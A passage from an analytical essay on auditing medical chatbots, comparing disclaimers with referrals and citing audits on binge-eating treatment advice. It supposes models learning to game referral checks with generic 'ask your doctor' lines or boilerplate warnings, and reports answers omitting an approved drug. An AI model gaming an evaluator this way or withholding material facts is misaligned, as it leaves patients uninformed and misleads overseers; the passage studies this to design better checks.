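A developer or regulator might prefer to check for something easier to detect, such as a disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model and 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they recommended that every medical answer include a disclaimer.

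A developer could raise that 0.97% to 100% by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, without telling any patient about a risk or an alternative. The disclaimer could be material to someone who believes a doctor has checked the chatbot's answers, but once she has read it, it is part of her total mix of information and repeating it adds nothing. In a separate test with medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that models that gave more accurate diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers, so a check for disclaimers alone would have tended to favour the less accurate models.

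A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health. Of these answers, 85% advised consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The two audits used different questions and models, so the 11% does not mean that disclaimers have become common again since 2025. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 models did so in fewer than 2%.

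Two people reading the same answer agreed only 77% of the time on whether it recommended a professional, even though the check for referrals looks simple.

One of the cases shows how little a referral can reveal about completeness. The models read about a person who binge eats several times a week, described by a clinician, a family member or the person herself. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. Flathers and colleagues recorded how often the answers recommended it:

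| Who asked | "What would you recommend?" | Asked about medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Family member | 36% | 83% |
| Patient | 18% | 79% |

Across all three versions of the open question, 92% of answers recommended seeing a professional. A judge that checked only for referrals would have passed nearly all of them, including most of the answers that did not tell the patient about the drug.

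It seems unlikely that the models left out the drug because they considered it unsuitable. When Flathers and colleagues asked models to rate possible treatments for the same patient, the 20 that had never recommended the drug to her in response to the open question gave it an average of 2.2 on a scale from −3 to 3. There may have been a reason for caution, since only the clinician's version named the diagnosis and the drug is a stimulant that can be dangerous for people with other eating disorders. But an answer could have mentioned the drug safely by explaining that a doctor would need to confirm the diagnosis first. Whether the omission was material depends on what patients would want to know, which the audit did not measure.

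A model trained to pass a check for referrals could learn to end every answer with "ask your doctor about the risks and alternatives". In the back-surgery example, that sentence mentions both subjects, but the woman still wouldn't learn about the 1% risk of paralysis or the exercise programme. An LLM judge that accepted generic referrals would reward the same habit. A judge that flagged every small omission could instead train the model to add long lists of minor warnings, much as companies already fill the risk sections of their annual reports with boilerplate.

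A developer could make this harder by giving no credit for any sentence that would fit just as well in an answer to a different question. "Consult a professional" would get no credit, while "this operation paralyses about 1% of patients" would count. The model could still learn to add specific but unimportant details, such as the length of the incision. To prevent that, the checker would again need information about which facts matter to patients.
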